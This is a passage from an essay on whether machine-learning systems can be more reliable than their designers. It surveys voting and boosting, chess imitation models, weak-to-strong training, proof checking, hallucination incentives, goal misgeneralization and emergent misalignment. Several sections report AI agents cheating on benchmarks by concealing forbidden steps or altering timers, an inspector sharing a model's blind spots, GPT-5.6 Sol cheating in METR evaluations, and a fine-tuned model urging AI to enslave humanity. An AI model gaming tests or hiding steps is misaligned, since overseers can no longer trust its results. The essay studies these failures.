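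In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Deborah Johnson (2015) replied that the gap is not inevitable. Whether anyone answers for a machine depends on people's decisions about how to build it, when to release it and what duties to attach to it. If a company chooses to release a machine nobody can control, people can hold the company responsible for that choice even though it could not foresee the particular accident. In many countries the law already does something similar by making the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if he took every precaution.

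Johnson's reply is convincing when the makers knew in general that the machine might surprise them, as anyone who trains a large network today does. It works less well for dividing responsibility among them. Samuel wrote his program, trained it and played against it, so it was clearly his. Thousands of people may contribute to a language model, as programmers, raters, managers and writers of its training text, and few of them decide whether to release it. A long chain can therefore leave many people partly responsible, with no agreement about how responsible each of them is.

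## Whether a learning system can be more reliable than its designers

Premise 5 is that people err, so what they design can be no more reliable than they are. Reliability here means the probability that a system does what people want on a stated range of cases, and the error rate is the probability that it does not. If the premise is true, a system's error rate on any task cannot be lower than that of the people who built or taught it.

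A pocket calculator is more reliable at multiplication than its engineers, who would get some answers wrong if they multiplied ten thousand pairs of eight-digit numbers by hand. Someone who believes that a product cannot be more reliable than its designers could reply that the engineers know the rule for multiplying and only slip when they apply it. But this reply limits products to what people could do if they never slipped, which allows them to be more reliable than any real person. Even this weaker limit fails for AlphaZero, whose programmers could not have found its moves however carefully they applied what they knew about chess.

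Work on early computers, whose vacuum tubes kept failing, partly explains what a system needs in order to err less than its makers.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how well a machine can work if each of its parts sometimes fails. He began with an obstacle that resembles premise 5: every output comes from a last component, so the machine cannot be more reliable than that component. He then showed how to get around it by having many components give the answer together.

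The simplest case is a vote. Suppose three judges each err with probability *η*, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges err or all three do, which has the probability

3*η*²(1 − *η*) + *η*³ = 3*η*² − 2*η*³

If each judge is right 90% of the time, *η* is 0.1 and the majority is wrong with probability 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028, so it is right 97.2% of the time.

In a machine, the part that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability *ε*, the error rate becomes *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³). A counter that fails once in a hundred times raises the 2.8% to 3.7%, still far below 10%. Von Neumann also worked out that if a machine repeats the vote at many successive stages and *ε* is 8%, the error rate settles at about 10%. If *ε* is a sixth or more, the errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss.

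To get below the error rate of the last component, he replaced each line in the machine with a bundle of lines. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. With components that fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions about 3% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 lines malfunctions two or three times in ten billion. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, which he called impractical with the technology of the time.

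The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, whom von Neumann thanked for discussions, had worked on an extreme version of the problem. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled assuming units that were right very slightly more than half the time. Voting still helps in that case, but if each voter is right 51% of the time, it takes about 13,500 independent voters for the majority to be right 99% of the time. When voters are right less than half the time, voting makes the result worse. If three judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

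All these figures are for judges who err independently. Suppose instead that each judge is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but some cases mislead every judge at once, for instance because the judges all studied the same faulty textbook. On the other cases, they err independently.

| Cases that mislead every judge | Error of one judge | Error of a majority of 3 | Error of a majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
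| None | 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 10% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Extra judges remove only the errors that the judges do not share. In the last row, the judges share all their errors, so the vote removes none of them.

Lines that branch from the same source carry the same errors, so von Neumann put a device in each bundle that shuffled the lines before the next vote. He warned that without the shuffling, a machine with feedback may preserve its errors instead of cancelling them.

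Nobody can shuffle programmers in the same way. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test in which people at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program was very reliable over a million test cases, but several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers evidently find the same parts of a problem difficult. A company that asks three teams to write the same software will therefore gain some reliability by taking a vote among the programs' outputs, but less than the formula suggests.

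### Boosting

Boosting, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s, produces voters that make different mistakes. It starts with rules that are slightly better than chance, such as "block the message if it contains *free*". At first, every training message has the same weight. The program picks a rule, then raises the weights of the messages that the rule got wrong and lowers the others until the rule is right on exactly half of the total weight. The next rule must beat chance on the new weights, so it must correctly classify some of the messages that the previous rule got wrong.

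Suppose ten messages each have a weight of 0.1, and the first rule gets four wrong. The program raises the weights of those four to 0.125 each and lowers the other six to 0.083, so that each group's weights add up to one half. After many rounds, all the rules vote. A rule with weighted error *e* gets ½ ln((1 − *e*)/*e*) votes, which is 0.20 for the first rule.

The *edge* of a rule, *γ*, is the amount by which its weighted error is below one half. Freund and Schapire proved that the share of training messages that the final vote gets wrong is at most

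exp(−2Σ*γ*²)

where the sum runs over all the rounds. With an edge of 0.1 in each of 300 rounds, the sum is 300 × 0.01 = 3 and the limit is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. So 300 rules, each with a weighted error of 40%, can form a vote that is almost never wrong on the training messages. If there are no more than 400 messages, it makes no mistakes at all.

In the proof, each message has a penalty that starts at 1. Each round multiplies the average penalty by √(1 − 4*γ*²), which is 0.98 for an edge of 0.1, so after 300 rounds the average is about 0.0022. Any message that the vote gets wrong has a penalty of at least 1, so no more than 0.22% of the messages can be wrong, slightly less than the simpler formula allows.

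This result covers only training error. A lookup table also makes no mistakes on the messages it has stored. To conclude anything about new mail, we also need the kind of argument that applied to the 1,000 candidate filters, which requires that the rules be simple compared with the number of messages and that future mail come from the same source. An error in the theorem is also just a disagreement with the label, whoever supplied it. If a careless person mislabelled one message in ten, a vote with no training error repeats all of those mistakes. In experiments that Thomas Dietterich published in 2000, boosting did much worse than a simpler voting method when many labels were wrong, because it kept raising the weights of the mislabelled examples.

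Boosting therefore shows that a system can be far more reliable than its parts. Because boosting treats the training labels as correct, it does not show that a system can be more reliable than whoever supplied them.

### Chess models that beat the players they imitated

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can play chess better than the people whose games it imitates. They trained small transformers on human games from a collection of about a billion on the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and were given no board, list of rules or indication of which players were good. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

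Under the paper's assumptions, a model that imitates its data perfectly cannot outperform the best player in that data. It picks each move as often as the players do on average, so its results are also an average of theirs. The improvement comes from *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours the likelier options when it picks one at random. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescales the new values to add up to 1.

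Suppose that in one position 40% of players find the best move and 20% choose each of three different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5, the squares of the probabilities are 0.16 for the best move and 0.04 for each blunder, so the model plays the best move 0.16/0.28 = 57% of the time. Near 0, it does so almost every time. This works like a vote among the players, which the best move wins because the blunders split the remaining votes. If 40% of the players had chosen the same blunder and only 30% had found the best move, the model would play that blunder almost every time at a temperature near 0.

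The researchers measured each model's strength in 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The first model therefore led the best players in its training data by 450 points or more, which under the Elo formula gives it an expected score above 90% against them.

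The third model did not get past a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues think its data were not diverse enough. In common positions, the players in that dataset agreed on a move more often than those in the other two. Random mistakes may explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't seem to explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. The 1500-rated player probably lacks knowledge that the 2000-rated player has, and a vote among players who all lack that knowledge can't supply it.

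Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions where an ordinary player might have made a game-losing mistake. The result shows that a model can have a lower error rate than every player it learned from, even though it trained only on their games. The paper cautions that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

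### Weak teachers and strong students

Unlike the chess experiment, in which the model had many teachers, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied a single teacher that is worse than the student could be. The researchers wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since no such systems were available, they used a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labelled a set of examples, some incorrectly, and the researchers trained a stronger model on those labels.

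They reported the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score the student would reach with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 75%, and the same student would have got 90% with correct labels, then the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or one half. The share was typically roughly that large on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 labelled examples for GPT-4, which came several years after GPT-2. Adding a term to the objective that let the student keep confident answers when they disagreed with the labels brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5. The share was much smaller when the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

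A student model can ignore its teacher's mistakes without knowing which they are. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) names two effects: the student corrects wrong labels, and it extends the labels to cases the teacher did not cover. Suppose a weak spam filter marks an honest lottery club's newsletters as spam but labels other clubs' newsletters correctly. The student, a language model, has learned from pre-training that all of these are club newsletters, so the simplest rule that fits most of the labels treats them all as honest. The student may also apply the rule to newsletters in Spanish, although the teacher labelled only English ones.

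Under certain assumptions, mathematicians can say how large the gain is. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends an earlier result on which the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. The geometry is easiest to see with squared errors. Let *t* be the correct answers, *w* the teacher's answers, and *s* the student's, and suppose the student picks the answers closest to the teacher's from a set of those it can represent. If *t* is in that set, and the set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members), then

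|*t* − *s*|² ≤ |*t* − *w*|² − |*w* − *s*|²

If the teacher's average squared error is 0.10 and the average squared disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student that agreed with its teacher about everything would be no more accurate than the teacher. The inequality relies heavily on the assumption that the student can represent the correct answers. When it cannot, disagreement may just mean that the student is making different errors from the teacher's.

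The same paper finds that the main limits come from the weak teacher and the objective. It recommends stopping training early, because a capable student trained for too long on faulty labels learns to reproduce the faults. The student in these experiments had also learned from its pre-training text, and the weak teacher seems only to have drawn out what that text had already taught. But the premise concerned the reliability of the people who teach a system, and here the student was more reliable than the teacher that gave it all its labels for the task.

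### Automated researchers and human ones

A student that learns from labels can only partly escape its teacher's errors, but a system that can try things out and measure the results doesn't need a teacher for each answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this kind of feedback to AI agents trying to improve the behaviour of other models. The researchers chose ten alignment failures, or ways in which models don't behave as people want, including flattering users, deceiving them and making claims that a source does not support.

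Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours and could see what the other agents had tried. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so raising a model from 60% to 80% scored one half. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

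For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and it took them 6.4 hours on average to get that far. On three, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

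The paper, two of whose three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, says that this is not a direct comparison. The agents repeatedly saw how their ideas scored and revised them, which the human researchers could not do. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck in measurement. A fairer comparison would let people iterate too, but few laboratories would pay for 150 human attempts when a researcher costs $150 an hour and an agent about $4. The 28 researchers did not design Claude, so the result compares Claude with experts in a field rather than with its designers.

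The evidence that the methods work at all is stronger. On another benchmark the agents never saw, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over, presumably because it is easier to do well on a single test for the wrong reasons.

Some agents tried to raise their scores without improving their methods. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or concealed a forbidden step. The program that approved each method's code also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. As with von Neumann's unshuffled lines, an agent and an inspector that share a model may share blind spots, so the actual rate of cheating could be higher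 than 2.4%.

### Checking instead of trusting

In mathematics, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and the check doesn't depend on who or what found the factors. Proofs can be checked the same way. In a language such as Lean, an author writes each step precisely enough for a program to test whether it follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The core of the checker is small compared with the programs that help people write proofs, and only the core has to be correct.

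The reliability of checked results then hardly depends on what produced them. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 900 are invalid. If the checker accepts every valid proof and one invalid proof in a million, it will accept 100 valid proofs and, on average, 0.0009 invalid ones. More than 99.999% of the accepted proofs are then valid, even though only 10% of the model's proofs were. A worse model would mainly reduce the number of accepted proofs.

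OpenAI published two collections of mathematics in 2026 that show the difference this makes. In August it announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. According to Quartz (2026), all ten came with Lean proofs with no step left unproved. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the arguments and that OpenAI staff helped to formalise them and took responsibility for their correctness.

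OpenAI presented the second, much larger collection on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

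The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that it revised fourteen more. If the proofs had been formal, the checker would have rejected the first step that depended on the wrong sign, but in an ordinary manuscript a person has to notice it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, considered seven relevant, and found only one with a formal proof.

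Readers have to judge the unchecked results by the reliability of their source. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of them to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those failures would help readers judge how far to trust an unchecked proof, but readers of a Lean proof can ignore them.

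A correct formal proof can still mislead, because the checker only verifies that it proves the formal statement. Someone has to check that this statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind. The statement "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, since there are no such numbers, but nobody learns anything about squares from it. It is also easy to misstate a question in Lean, where subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Techno-Science adds that a formal proof does not show that a result is new or important.

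### Who checks the checker

A proof checker is itself a program, and another program compiled it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed why this matters. In this Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained a trick he had played with a compiler for the programming language C.

1. He changed the compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and added a secret password, which would let him log in as any user.
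2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. So he made a further change: when the compiler recognised its own source code, it inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source code.

From then on, the compiler's clean source code produced a corrupted compiler, which turned the login program's clean source code into a corrupted login program. Nobody could have found the fault by reading the source code of either program. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that an attacker could do the same with other programs that handle code, or with instructions built into the hardware.

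The same trick could make a proof checker accept a chosen false theorem, so even reading the checker's source code carefully can't prove that the running checker is sound. But Thompson planted his fault deliberately. An accidental compiler fault would have to make the checker accept false proofs while otherwise working normally, which is possible but much less likely.

David A. Wheeler set out a defence in his 2009 PhD dissertation. An unrelated compiler compiles the clean source code of the suspect one, and the resulting compiler then compiles the same source code again. If the process is deterministic and the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final result will match it bit for bit. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's trick, the two will differ, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick. Programmers have likewise written several independent checkers for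 Lean proofs. These methods don't give certainty, but they return the problem to one that von Neumann had dealt with, which is whether separate components are likely to fail in the same way.

### The conditions for beating the designers

A system can be more reliable than its designers and teachers if their errors are at least partly independent, because combining their answers then cancels some of the mistakes. It can also be more reliable if it gets feedback from something other than human opinion. A person rating answers can't reliably reward a better one if he can't tell that it's better, whereas the rules of chess determine who won regardless of what anyone thinks of the moves. Either condition can be enough. The chess models trained on weak players met only the first, since they got no feedback on their own play, and AlphaZero met only the second, since it had no human games whose errors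 it could average out.

Both routes also need a correct statement of what people want. Judges who vote on the wrong question will agree on the wrong answer, and Lean will certify a theorem that nobody meant to ask about. Premise 5 still partly applies here, because this statement usually comes from people, and neither votes nor proofs will correct it. But stating a task is often far easier than doing it. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, while Wiles's proof runs to more than a hundred pages. People can therefore state a task correctly and leave the work to a machine that does it better than they could. For most tasks outside games and mathematics, however, nobody has managed to write such a statement.

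## Which design choices limit reliability

When builders can't state exactly what they want, they train the model to fit a simpler substitute, such as a score, a set of examples or a test. Wherever the substitute differs from the real aim, the model can fail even though every program ran as written. Researchers can often trace such failures to one decision, rather than just to the general human fallibility cited in Premise 5, and in several cases they have reduced the failures by changing that decision.

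### Scores that reward guessing

Language models sometimes make confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations partly to how people grade tests of language models.

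Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points from answering. This is more than 0 when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If a wrong answer costs nothing, even a wild guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess with a 30% chance of being right | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
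|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks mark answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model that knows 20 answers out of 100 and says "I don't know" to the rest scores 20. A model that knows the same 20 but guesses on the rest and gets 4 of them right scores 24, despite making 76 false statements. If each wrong answer lost a point, the second model would score −52 and the first would still score 20.

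*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on a set of factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer mistakes because it often declined to answer.

Benchmarks affect a model's parameters indirectly. Companies use benchmark scores to decide which training methods to keep and which models to release, and they often use the same marking scheme as a reward in post-training. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, varying only the reward's penalty for wrong answers, from 0 to 20.

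With no penalty, the model answered every puzzle and was wrong about 15% of the time. With penalties of 1 to 5, it was wrong less than 2% of the time. It declined 60–95% of the hard puzzles but only 5–10% of the easy ones, so it had learned to tell the two apart. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether. On competition mathematics, a somewhat larger model gave 11.4% wrong answers without a penalty and 6.25% with a penalty of 1, while its share of correct answers fell by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined a third of the questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers with little loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

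Getting the same effect by instructing a finished model seems to be much harder. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model that is right 90% of the time averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while a model that never answers scores 0.

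The Nature paper's results are a little more encouraging, because its four models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer more often as the stated stakes rose. But all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, which may explain their different results on how much instructions help.

### Why models guess in the first place

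Marking schemes explain why post-training fails to remove hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues also prove a theorem about why hallucinations arise in pre-training. It assumes that the training text contains no false statements.

The theorem compares making statements with judging them. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for how many there are of each. Any language model can serve as a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise. Now test this judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements as they occur in the training text and half of it errors picked at random. If *m* is the share it misjudges, then

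error rate of the model ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the frequencies in the training text. Pre-training tends to make *δ* small.

The proof adds up two kinds of mistake. Suppose the judge accepts a share *s* of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model produces one of them with a probability of at least *s*. Suppose also that the judge rejects valid statements that make up a share *r* of the training text. If the model's probabilities match the text, it must give a total of about *r* to statements with a probability of at most 1/|*E*| each. The valid ones among them can account for no more than |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest of *r* must go to errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least *s* + *r*, less the two corrections, and *s* + *r* equals 2*m* because each kind of mistake concerns half of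 the test.

Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the first correction is tiny. No pattern connects a person's name to a date, so nobody can tell whether a birthday is right if the training text doesn't mention it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using a method that goes back to Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear there only once, about 20% of further mentions will concern people whose birthdays the sample didn't include. A pre-trained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely misspell a word or get the capital of France wrong, because spelling follows patterns and the capital appears in thousands of documents.

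This result fits poorly with premise 5, which assumes that errors in the product come from errors by people. Here the people who wrote the text made no mistakes, but the model still makes them because its builders trained it to imitate text that they could only sample. Real training text does contain falsehoods, and models repeat some of them.

Critics have questioned how much the theory explains. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined facts by what could appear in the documents, not by what is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The newer theorem largely avoids this problem because it lets us count any set of statements as errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that marking schemes encourage guessing but argues that they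 only add to a basic rate of hallucination caused by flawed data and limits on what any model can compute or learn.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* answers that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. This is correct and consistent with the theorem, since a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors and has a large *δ*. But the two sides are partly talking about different things, because declining turns a wrong answer into a missing one, and someone who needs the answer still doesn't have it. Three of the four people who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI, and a company that sells language models has an interest in blaming the people who design benchmarks. Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments suggest that companies can do a good deal about the problem themselves by changing the reward.

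### The coin at the end of the level

A model trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. The best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past monsters and pits to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

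After the agent became good at the game, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the monsters and pits, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned as many points in training as going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. They consider it potentially worse than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent pursuing a wrong goal can do more damage than one that just gets stuck.

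The faulty decision was in the design of the levels, not the reward. It was easy to overlook because the game's designers had put the coin at the end by default. Adding more levels doesn't help if they all share the same regularity. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to train agents that found coins anywhere.

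A little variety in training isn't always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within increasingly large regions around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then a poor guide to the cheese.

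In other cases, the builders may not have decided what they want. The same researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the builders wanted the colour or the shape. The training levels didn't distinguish between the two, so the agent's choice came from its inductive bias. *CoinRun* (2023) claims to have solved the original problem with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any reward. Such an agent still needs some basis for preferring coins to walls.

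These agents were small networks that played arcade games, so the experiments can't show how often today's language models learn wrong goals. But the experiments do show that an agent can perform well on a correct reward and still have learned a wrong goal.

### Fifty networks with the same score

In CoinRun, every agent trained on the original levels learned much the same wrong goal. A training procedure can also leave the outcome to chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained fifty image-recognition networks on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images. The researchers then tested them on harder images, including distorted versions of the same pictures.

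| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Familiar objects in unusual positions and settings | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

Accuracy fell on distorted pictures, as expected, but the last column matters more. The networks differed over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary images hardly predicted its score on distorted ones. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure *underspecified*, because it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

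Although the networks had the same overall accuracy on the ordinary images, two of them typically gave different answers for 16% of those images. They disagreed on about half of the photographs of objects in unusual settings.

Larger networks with more training data did far better on distorted images but had the same problem. The researchers also found it in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions, again with only random differences, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Results varied more on these pictures than on the standard test. Two versions gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities for every familiar camera, but not for the new one. A hospital with the new camera could not have used the usual test results to choose between them.

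This fault differs from one that the training data encourage. D'Amour and colleagues mention a system for recognising skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in the training pictures, so retraining would probably produce the same fault, and the remedy is to change the pictures. When a procedure is underspecified, some of the models it returns may be sound, and the builder's mistake is to pick one without a test that would distinguish the sound models from the faulty ones. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check a model under conditions that matter for its use, such as a new camera or a darker skin type.

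The networks in this study are old, so its exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. The reasoning still applies wherever developers choose between models by a single score, because an average over familiar cases doesn't measure how a model performs on unfamiliar ones.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adapt a language model to a special task by briefly training it further on examples of that task, which is called fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, showed that fine-tuning can also substantially change how the model behaves outside the task, which developers might not expect. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. All the examples were about code.

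The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of Alibaba's open models for programming.

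Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so the cause wasn't simply more training on code. Fine-tuning on the same kind of insecure code didn't produce it either when the user had asked for the code for teaching purposes. The model apparently learned something from the deception in the original examples, and not just from the code.

This probably happens because the same parameters serve many tasks, as the single bias did for "lottery" and "meeting" in the spam filter. Training makes whatever change most easily lowers the penalty. A model has read a lot of text by and about people who deceive others, so shifting generally towards that sort of character may be easier than learning a special rule about code. Researchers at OpenAI found support for this in June 2025. They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest for the speech of villains and other immoral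 characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour also undid most of the misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead suggests that narrow training weakens the effects of the model's earlier safety training, so behaviour from before that training returns. Both explanations may be partly true, but the second must account for why training on the teaching examples, which contained equally insecure code, did not have the same effect.

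The researchers produced this fault on purpose, but a company could produce it by accident if it fine-tuned a model on old code without checking for security holes. If the company then tested only the code the model writes, it would miss the most serious effects.

### Tests that mark good work wrong

All these remedies depend on tests, and people make mistakes in tests too. SWE-bench Verified, for several years one of the main programming benchmarks, gives a model a real bug report from a software project, then runs the project's tests on the model's fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

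That comes to at least 82 problems, or about one in six of the set. A test might, for example, require a particular function name that the fault report never mentions. A programmer working only from the report would fail it, while a model that had seen the original repair in training could pass. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems. A high score on such a benchmark can therefore reflect memory rather than skill, and a model may fail because the test is flawed. If developers use similar tests as a reward in post-training, the training algorithm makes correct repairs less likely whenever a flawed test rejects them.

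Tests can also pass work that should fail. A model that has to make a slow program faster might instead alter the clock that measures it. This is related to what happened in CoinRun, but the agent there earned nothing by running past the coin, whereas a model that cheats on a test gets the full reward, and training then strengthens the habit.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had to decide how to count cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Depending on how METR counted the cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. METR did not consider these figures robust.

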